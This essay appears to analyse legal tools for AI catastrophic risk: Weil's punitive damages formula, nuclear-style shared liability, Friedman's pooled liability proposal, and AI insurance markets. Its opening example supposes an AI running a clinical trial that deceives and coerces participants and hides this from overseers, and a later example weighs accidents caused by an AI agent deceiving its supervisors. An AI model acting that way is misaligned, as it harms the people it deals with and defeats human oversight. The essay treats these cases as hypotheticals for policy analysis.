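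Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and whoever deployed it could not have been confident that any failure would be this small. A court finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the 100 participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to compensation.

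This example leaves out the step of dividing by the chance of the smaller accident. If that chance was 1%, the developer expected to pay only $20 million in punitive damages for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion. The award is large enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen.

The full formula, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can include the missing step. A plaintiff's punitive award S is

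S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that no court could collect for, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction, explained below, equals 1 if there is only one kind of accident. In the example with the $10 billion award, N is $100 million. If the accident had a 1% chance of happening and did $10 million of damage, CT is $100,000. The victims' combined loss is 100 times CT, so together they receive 100 times N, or $10 billion.

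But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system actually did. CT would then be $10 million, and the victims would share only $100 million. The developer would pay a hundredth of what it should, so a statute that adopted the formula would have to define CT as the harm expected beforehand.

### Precautions that reduce both risks

A developer that fears a large damages award will look for the cheapest way to avoid the accident that triggers it. If that precaution does nothing to prevent the disaster, the award has not reduced the risk of disaster. Weil therefore gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would also make the disaster less likely.

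Weil uses an elasticity to measure how much precautions that reduce a plaintiff's expected injury also reduce the chance of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the chance of disaster, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the chance of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average across all compensable harm.

Suppose that the developer in the $100 million example faces two equally harmful kinds of accident, each with a 1% chance. One is caused by an AI agent deceiving its supervisors and has an elasticity of 0.9. The other is caused by simple arithmetic mistakes and has an elasticity of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Without the weighting, each accident would carry an extra $5 billion in damages. The weighting raises that to $9 billion for deception and lowers it to $1 billion for arithmetic mistakes. The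 expected total is still $100 million, but the developer now has much more reason to work on preventing deception.

The formula is also meant to stop developers from lowering their expected bill for a disaster by preventing only small accidents. If a developer halves the chance of the small accident without reducing the chance of disaster, the award for each accident doubles and the developer's expected bill for the disaster stays the same. A precaution that reduces the chance of disaster lowers the bill even if small accidents remain as common as before.

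### Insurance before release

Lawsuits come after the harm, and a developer that underestimates the danger may not worry about them. Weil therefore proposes requiring liability insurance before a developer deploys a dangerous system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and set the amount of cover. The developer would then have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford, or investors to put up enough capital to do without one.

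Insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. Weil gives the example of Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not take the risk of human extinction seriously. An insurer would set the premium according to its own view of the danger. The developer would also pay as soon as it deployed the system, instead of years later when a court reached judgment. In Gan's model the whole race lasts 18 months, so a judgment could come after it had ended.

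The more a developer can insure, the less its punitive damages have to cover. Weil would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable and let developers raise it by proving that they can buy more coverage. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover losses up to that amount, and the punitive formula would apply to anything larger. This approach depends on whether insurers can price such risks.

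### Can a jury estimate the risk?

No court has figures for how often advanced AI destroys $1 trillion of value, and experts disagree enormously about the danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes estimating the risk separately for each route to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking the route, and another the chance that it would do so if capable. Multiplying the two chances by the harm for each route, then adding up the results, gives a minimum for N, because the tests may miss some routes.

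The estimate must also be of the risk at the time of training or deployment. Weil would ask what a reasonable person would have thought then, given what the developer knew or should have known. Once the clinical trial has gone wrong, people will probably shut the system down, so its remaining danger is small. The accident also makes the system look more dangerous than it may have seemed before. Investigators can use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but they should not raise their estimate of the original risk because of it.

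Weil thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as their errors roughly cancel out. If some set damages too high and others too low, developers can still expect to pay about the right amount on average. But this works only if developers can pay the higher awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $10 billion would pay an average of $5.5 billion.

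To limit juries' discretion, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula that raises damages according to how many items an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight and many are matters of degree. He would rather have a rough estimate of the right quantity. He also argues that regulators need to know how large the risk is to decide how strict to be, and must judge this before any accident has shown them how a system fails. That is fair, but a regulator can require tests on a rough belief that a danger is serious, while a jury has to estimate the risk as a number, and a tenfold error turns $10 billion in damages into $100 billion.

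### When the award is too large, or no accident comes

An award can itself exceed what a developer can pay. If K is the most it can pay, the formula works fully only when p × L/q is no more than K. The largest loss the formula can fully cover is therefore K × q/p, the developer's limit multiplied by the number of small accidents for every disaster. Weil explains that punitive damages can deal with losses up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there are 1,000 small accidents for every disaster, but only up to ten times the maximum if there are ten.

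The largest policy currently available is about $10 billion. At that limit, a ratio of 1,000 covers a loss of $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each, while a ratio of ten covers $100 billion. In the example with a ratio of 100, the $10 billion award uses up the entire policy.

This limit weakens the formula's protection against developers that prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose the developer in that example reduces the chance of a small accident from 1% to 0.1% and leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. The correct award rises to $100 billion. If the developer can pay only $10 billion, its expected bill falls from $100 million to $10 million. Weil acknowledges that developers might do this, and the elasticity weighting helps by directing awards toward other kinds of small accidents. But it cannot help if every kind becomes so rare that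 the developer can't pay the correct award.

The worst case for the proposal is a capable system that gives no warning, either because it behaves well until it can do great damage or because nobody notices the smaller damage it does. Weil thinks that many dangerous systems would still give warning, because they would be short-sighted, have narrow goals, or try something ambitious and fail. He adds that the rule can work without any accidents, as long as developers think they might happen. If developers are confident that no smaller accident will come before a disaster, he accepts that other policies would be needed. Nobody knows the ratio of small accidents to disasters, so nobody knows how much of the risk the proposal would cover.

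Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability when harm exceeds a developer's assets, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. In his example, a firm with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and chooses among three levels of precaution. The table adds the cost of each level to the damages the firm would expect to pay. The last column also includes Weil's punitive award, assuming that small accidents are always 50 times as likely as the disaster.

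| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total with Weil's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability alone, the firm chooses basic precautions. Under negligence, it would upgrade to advanced precautions if a court accepted those as reasonable care, since it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court demanded comprehensive precautions, as the size of the possible loss would justify, the firm would save money by ignoring the standard and keeping basic precautions. So negligence helps here only if courts require less than the best available care. Weil's award makes comprehensive precautions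 the cheapest choice. The award is $3.9 billion per accident, which the firm can pay. If small accidents were only 20 times as likely as the disaster, the award would be $9.75 billion, more than the firm could pay.

### What the law allows

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The US Supreme Court has also used the constitutional right to due process to limit how far these damages can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation.

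Weil replies that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter people whom compensation alone would deter too little, and that this can be necessary even where there is no malice. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar case decades ago, but courts did not follow them, and Weil told AXRP that people should not expect courts to follow him either. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness for its own courts. He thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, because it would warn developers in advance of what they could owe.

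### Centre or supplement

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung proposed a smaller role for tort law in a 2024 article, to which Weil's *Centerpiece* essay replies. By Weil's account, they see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and they worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Some developers might also press on despite the threat of lawsuits.

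Weil wants liability to be the main tool for making AI safe, with regulation used where liability falls short. Regulators would have to work out which precautions are needed, whereas liability leaves that to developers, who know more about their own systems. Regulation is good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them discover new ones. Liability could change developers' behaviour even before the first case if a legislature announced the rules in advance, because developers would expect to pay for harm they caused.

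The dispute over innovation is partly about who receives the benefits of AI. Weil argues that strict liability would hold back a system only when its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits that developers cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would avoid answering useful questions that might lead to a lawsuit, such as questions about safe doses of a medicine. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to arrange.

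He also notes in his 2026 article that, under both negligence and strict liability, a developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. This problem seems especially serious for Weil's formula, because a developer's own tests could supply the figure for N. If a test finds a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, that result could be used to calculate the developer's punitive damages. Weil's standard also counts what a developer should have known, but that is harder to prove if nobody ran the test.

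Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harm or to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for their directors after some catastrophes. He doubts these would be enough. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that the US should build on tort law. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks under independent supervision. His case is stronger than Weil's on the search for unknown dangers, because Weil's damages depend on information that liability gives developers a reason not to collect.

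### What happens to the race

Weil's proposal makes cutting safety more expensive without changing the prize for winning. In the invented example from the first section, a developer gained 17 from a cut in testing that added a 1% chance of a disaster causing 5,000 in harm. The developer had only 1,000 in assets, so its expected cost was 10. Under Weil's formula, it would also pay for the other 4,000, which adds 40 to the expected cost. If the cut also added a 10% chance of a smaller accident, each accident would carry an extra 400 in damages, which the developer could pay. Its total expected cost would be 50, more than the 17 it gained, so the cut would lose money.

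If the chance of a smaller accident were only 0.5%, the correct award would be 8,000. The developer could pay at most 1,000, so its total expected cost would be 15 and cutting safety would be profitable again.

The developer that took the risk pays the damages, so they do not cancel out when it compares itself with its rivals, as the harm from a shared catastrophe can. If the same law applies to every developer, each has a reason to take care whatever its rivals do. But developers could relocate, and a court might struggle to collect from one that has few assets where the victims live. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the US and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits it may not be feasible. Governments that build AI would be even harder to deter, because the law generally shields them from such claims.

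A large award could make a race worse. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little to lose, and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil's proposal could put a developer in this position after a fairly small accident, because the award reflects a disaster that did not happen. Compulsory insurance would reduce the danger if the policy covered punitive damages.

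Weil accepts that liability would also not address some of the pressure that developers put on one another. In his example, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts someone. The victims might sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta responsible for the rush. To address this, he suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions, which could allow rivals to agree to slow down.

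## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance and a bill shared among rivals

American nuclear law can make a company pay for a competitor's accident, which courts do not normally do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every company that runs a large commercial reactor must insure against an accident at its own plant. It must also help pay if an accident at any other plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

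Utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which nobody was selling. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that Congress passed the Act to guarantee money for accident victims and remove an obstacle to private investment. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

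### Two layers and a cap

Each plant site must carry as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

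If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the operators of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, up to a limit for each reactor. They owe this money only after the accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying up to the limit would take more than six years.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
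| Second | All operators, at $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | All operators, at $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

The total also caps liability. If the damage exceeds it, Congress decides whether to provide more money and where to find it.

The Act also channels liability to the operator, who must cover all the damages courts award to the public, whoever else was involved. After a severe release of radiation, operators lose most of their legal defences, so their liability is close to strict. Every other property and liability policy in the US excludes nuclear accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that making one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to the industry, because they need not cover several companies for the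 same accident.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for US states, takes the opposite approach to AI. It would allow joint and several liability along the supply chain, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company a court held liable. It would spread liability among companies that helped supply the same system, whereas Price-Anderson's second layer reaches competitors that had nothing to do with the accident.

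Japan has agreed to help fund a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders fear that, despite channelling, they could be liable for a meltdown. US officials have promised them verbally that they would not be, but have not yet put that promise in legal form, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report.

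### Who pays for a careless operator

Suppose an accident costs the public $10 billion. The first layer pays $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion comes to $100 million per reactor. The operator at fault pays the same amount per reactor as competitors that did nothing wrong, regardless of its safety record. If it owns only one reactor, it pays about 1% of the excess it caused.

The second layer therefore gives an operator little financial reason to prevent its own accidents, and gives its competitors little reason to intervene. If one careless operator adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of this accident each year, the expected cost to the others is $10,000 a year for each reactor they own. Operators have other, stronger reasons to be careful, since a serious accident can destroy a reactor and the NRC can revoke a licence.

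Critics of the Act object mainly to the cap, which they see as a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 released radiation from three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply to each of the three reactors. Damage on the same scale would exceed that cap by more than $42 billion.

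The yearly value of that protection depends on how often such accidents happen, which nobody knows. If a site had one every 10,000 years, the cap would save its operator about $4.2 million a year, nearly three times the average site premium of $1.5 million. If it had one every million years, the cap would save $42,000 a year. Both frequencies are only illustrations, but they show how much estimates of the subsidy can differ when people disagree about the risk.

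Supporters of the Act reply that victims have a secure source of compensation and may get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits, but this does not address the complaint about deterrence. Trout addresses it by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A company with compulsory insurance and a liability cap well above its assets may therefore bear more of the risk than one with unlimited liability that it could never pay. He adds that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably make companies do less of the risky activity without making them more careful. That might be an advantage for AI, because in Gan's model of the race, slowing down reduces risk the most.

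Trout's argument works better for the first layer than for the second, because operators pay for the first through their own premiums, while most of the money in the second comes from their competitors. For contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, the Act relies even less on liability. The government pays all their accident claims, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules and prosecute employees who knowingly break them.

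### How Three Mile Island cost the whole industry

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of coverage, which was then $140 million. They also paid the operator $300 million under its property insurance, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. Other operators owed nothing under the second layer, and no accident since has reached it.

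According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the accident still provoked a reaction from the public and regulators that severely damaged the industry's profits and slowed its growth. Joseph Rees called his history of the American industry after Three Mile Island *Hostages of Each Other*. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the disaster.

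The operators responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure. But when managers at one plant ignored its warnings, INPO sent the warnings to the owner's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

INPO also has influence through insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, sells this cover. NEIL insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, so an operator that left INPO would risk losing the insurance it needs to run a reactor.

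ANI, which sells the first layer, sends engineers to inspect plants and adds surcharges for those that do badly. Its ratings agree fairly well with those of the NRC and INPO. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

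This is good evidence that insurers can judge nuclear danger, but not that they reduced it. Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers can reduce harm by pricing, inspecting and refusing cover, despite moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites several scholars who think INPO raised standards across the industry. He concedes that Three Mile Island happened while ANI was insuring operators, and that it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without ANI. The absence of a larger accident since 1979 fits the view that INPO and NEIL made plants safer, but such accidents are rare anyway and the NRC was supervising the same plants. The threat of tighter regulation also seems to have helped keep INPO effective.

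Operators also shared an interest in keeping their failings quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built its reactors, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Friedman's proposal for AI developers

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if one of the companies developing the most advanced AI causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others must cover the rest. He modeled the plan on US state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the claims that a failed insurer owes.

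He would normally make the developer at fault spend everything it has before the others pay. This is much stricter than Price-Anderson, under which an operator can cause billions of dollars of damage and owe only its equal share. But he sees a case for making the others pay sooner if bankruptcy would delay important safety work or let a less careful company buy the developer's staff and technology. They could then start paying once the damages reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or when an official decides they should.

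The other developers would split the bill according to how risky each one is. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's risk from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI. A safer developer would owe less after a rival's catastrophe, which is meant to reward it for taking care.

Because each developer could have to pay for the others' mistakes, each would have a reason to monitor the others. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for keeping AI under control. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that take more precautions. He also proposes an antitrust exemption so that rivals could cooperate on safety.

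### A three-firm example

This example adds two rivals to the invented example in the first section. Firm A is the developer that gains 17 by cutting its safety testing: 15 from a better chance at the prize and 2 from lower costs. The cut adds a 1% chance of 5,000 in public harm, and A has only 1,000 in assets.

If the harm happens, A pays 1,000 and leaves 4,000 unpaid. Under Friedman's plan, firms B and C must pay the rest. B counts as three times as risky as C under the formula, so B owes 3,000 and C owes 1,000, which both can afford.

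| Expected effect of A's cut | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain from the prize and lower costs | 17 | 17 |
| A's damages | 10 | 10 |
| B's damages | 0 | 30 |
| C's damages | 0 | 10 |
| Harm left with victims | 40 | 0 |
| A's profit from the cut | 7 | 7 |
| Combined benefit to the firms if A does not cut | 8 | 48 |

The last row leaves out the prize because one of the three firms wins it either way. Without sharing, stopping A's cut to testing would save the firms a combined 10 in damages, but they would give up the 2 that A saves on testing. With sharing, they would save 50 in damages. Sharing therefore gives B and C a much stronger reason to stop A, but A still gains 7 if they fail.

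An earlier trigger would make the cut more attractive. If B and C had to take over once A had paid 400, A's expected damages would fall from 10 to 4 and its profit would rise from 7 to 13. This is the moral hazard in Friedman's plan. He suggests treating the other developers' early payments as loans that the developer at fault must repay, which would restore most of the deterrence if A could repay them.

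He also argues that some moral hazard could be useful, since firms that expect a rival to be reckless have more reason to restrain it. This depends on B and C being able to restrain A, because otherwise the moral hazard only makes them pay more often.

### Does a shared bill weaken the race?

Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that sharing the bill would counteract the race because developers would monitor one another and cooperate. In the example, though, the prize for being first is worth the same, and cutting safety still improves A's chance of winning it by just as much.

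B's incentives to cut its own testing hardly change either. B would owe 3,000 after A's disaster whether it had been careful or careless, so the debt cancels out when B compares its choices. The shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out in the same way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. B can reduce what it expects to pay for A only by making A safer or by reducing its share of the bill.

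Helping A could be worthwhile for B. If B gave A a safety tool that halved the added chance of disaster, B's expected bill would fall from 30 to 15. This is the most convincing part of Friedman's case, because developers otherwise have little reason to pay for tools that rivals can easily copy. Some of the benefit might disappear if A went faster because its system was safer, as developers do in Gan's model.

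Policing A is harder. B and C would need to know what testing A had done, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues find in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI developers reveal too little about their testing for anyone to verify their safety claims. B and C would also need some way to punish A. NEIL can insist on INPO membership because the NRC requires the insurance that NEIL sells. Friedman's mutual would be voluntary, so A could ignore its standards and go without cover.

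The formula for dividing the bill could have a more direct effect on the race. If B used less computing power and the formula then rated it the same as C, its share of A's bill would fall from 3,000 to 2,000. With a 1% chance of disaster, B's expected saving is 10, which might be enough to discourage it from expanding. But the formula would also charge B for computing power that it used to make its systems safer. The measures Friedman suggests reflect a developer's size more than its care, so B could double its testing and owe as much as before.

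Price-Anderson's history partly tests whether shared liability makes rivals cooperate. Trout notes that Congress added the shared second layer in 1975, and he doubts that a similar arrangement would be enough to make AI developers cooperate. INPO and NEIL appeared only after Three Mile Island had damaged every operator's reputation, so four years of shared liability had not been enough to produce them. The comparison is a little unfair to Friedman, because the cost of a nuclear accident is divided among many reactors. With only three AI developers, each would owe a large part of the bill and have more reason to act before a disaster.

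Sharing a bill among so few firms also makes one disaster more likely to bankrupt them all. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the US. A few very large companies might cover a bill the size of Katrina's, but not one the size of COVID-19's. His plan also works only if courts hold the first developer liable. Its rivals would have a reason to help it win in court, or to settle before damaging evidence came out, as the nuclear operators did in the Three Mile Island case.

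Sharing the bill would slow the race most if it led developers to agree on how fast to release new systems. They would have good reason to, since their combined benefit from avoiding A's cut rises from 8 to 48. Friedman's examples of agreements cover safety practices, audits and shared tools but not the pace of development, which his antitrust exemption would also have to cover.

### Why reactors are easier to insure together

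Price-Anderson covers 95 reactors at known, licensed sites that engineers can visit, and its members are easy to identify. A law on AI would have to decide which developers belong to the pool and which accidents count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what is an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should have.

Reactors and their licensing rules also change slowly, so inspectors have had years to learn how existing plants fail. In July 2026, the NRC called its proposed licensing rules its most comprehensive update in decades. By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. An audit of one model may therefore reveal little about the next.

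A nuclear operator also has less to gain from cutting safety than an AI developer does. It may save money on maintenance, but it can't shut out its competitors by being first. A power station in Japan can't take customers from one in Pennsylvania, so American operators lose little business to foreign plants that don't contribute to the second layer. A foreign AI developer, however, could sell the same service to the same customers as an American rival without owing anything for that rival's disaster.

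Countries have agreed to share some nuclear costs across borders. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country responsible and €300 million from the treaty's members together. Another treaty would add up to about $57 million for an accident in the US, where the industry itself could owe $16.3 billion. Neither treaty had to deal with a foreign company that could win a technological race by staying out. A government could make foreign AI developers join the pool before selling in its market, but they could still build systems abroad and sell them elsewhere.

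## Insurers and AI developers: prices, exclusions and a proposed mandate

American reactor owners have to buy liability insurance, and only one pool of insurers sells it. AI developers buy theirs on the open market, largely because business customers expect them to have it. Raising premiums or refusing cover will discourage a developer from cutting back on safety only if the developer needs the policy and the insurer can tell how careful the developer is.

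### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for regulation by insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer has to estimate how much harm a customer will do, so it has to find out what precautions the customer takes. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. It can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less, make customers pay part of each loss and turn away those that ignore its standards. American car insurers, for example, tested how well cars protect people in a crash long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

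Trout's 2025 article lists several reasons for insurers to reduce danger, even though danger is what makes people buy insurance. For instance, lower risk makes policies affordable to more customers, and a customer that agrees to take precautions is probably a good one to have.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to make their customers safer. If one insurer pays to reduce a customer's risk, a competitor that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium. Insurers also underprice risks to win business, and some help customers comply only on paper or hide information. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses.

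An insurer saves the same amount whether its customer harms fewer people or the victims fail to prove their case. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached those employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to improve how they treated their staff.

Trout collects evidence that the effect of insurance varies with the kind of accident. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced it. One study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but another found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

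### Why cyber insurance bought little security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because it also covers a fast-changing technology with a short history of losses. A decade ago, a company hit by a cyberattack was most likely to find cover in its general liability policy, according to a National Law Review article on AI exclusions (clauses that remove a class of losses from a policy). Insurers then excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and sold separate ones. They struggled to price the new policies and lost heavily in the 2010s, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so they raised premiums and narrowed coverage.

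According to Trout, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) found that insurers in this market hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced customers' liability but increased the risk of harm. A company that keeps the cause of a breach off the record is harder to sue, but then neither other companies nor insurers that set prices from past claims can learn from its mistake.

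The premiums were also too small to change much. According to Trout, they are typically between 0.05% and 0.5% of a policy's maximum payout, so a company with $1 million of cover pays between $500 and $5,000 a year. That might pay for someone to read a questionnaire about the company's security, but not for an engineer to test its network. Even the best answers can't save the company more than the premium.

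Even an insurer that spent more would find it hard to know which precautions to ask for. Attackers change their tactics, so this year's precautions may not stop next year's attack. A company's security also depends on how secure other companies are, since attackers can get in through a supplier or move on to an easier target.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the largest policies, which a few big insurers sell. Trout reports that these insurers invest in modelling attacks and helping customers prevent them. Insurers have also begun to pool their data on losses, and Trout thinks they now price cyber risk fairly well overall. Good pricing suggests that insurers can predict the average loss, but not that their customers have become safer. In 2021, Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data and technology had changed insurers' behaviour very little.

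AI developers are more like the buyers of these large policies than like small businesses. There are only a few of them, and each could buy enough insurance to make close inspection worthwhile.

### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most policies that would pay for an AI loss today don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A business with a silent policy pays the same premium however carelessly it uses AI, which is a moral hazard. Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business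 in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents.

Insurers have started to remove this silent cover. In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) became available to American insurers from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes widely used policy forms. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising out of generative AI. The National Law Review article warns that an insurer may not have to show that AI was the only cause. Berkley, an insurance company, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that may reach any claim involving the use, development or failure of AI. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

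It is less clear how many policies contain these clauses. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, but an insurer can file a clause without putting it into customers' policies. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest American insurers, can use Verisk's exclusions, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

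When an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the business that uses the AI has to pay for them itself, at least up to the value of its assets. This gives the business more reason to choose a safer system, or to ask the developer to share the loss. But the insurer no longer has any reason to check how the business uses AI, and victims may go unpaid if the business goes bankrupt.

In a 2026 letter to leading insurers, the head of broking at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" that would cause uncertainty and disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. If this pressure only preserves silent cover, the moral hazard will remain. Policies that name AI and price it separately would be better for safety, and Marsh accepts in the letter that brokers and insurers need to work out how to handle AI agents.

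Some insurers already sell such policies, but the coverage limits are low. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out many systems, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what their models do.

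### What developers can buy for themselves

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained insurance for emerging AI risks through Aon. One figure for the coverage was as much as $300 million, but Semafor notes that the amount was disputed. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

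Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The warning is weak evidence on its own, because companies commonly list many risks before they sell shares, as an expert told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, an insurer that specialises in AI, made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal, saying that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

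Developers can pay for much more than they can insure. thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $50 million | The most Munich Re's policy for AI errors will pay |
| $300 million | The highest reported figure for OpenAI's cover in 2025 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
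| $20 billion | The most that Trout thinks one company could insure by combining policies |
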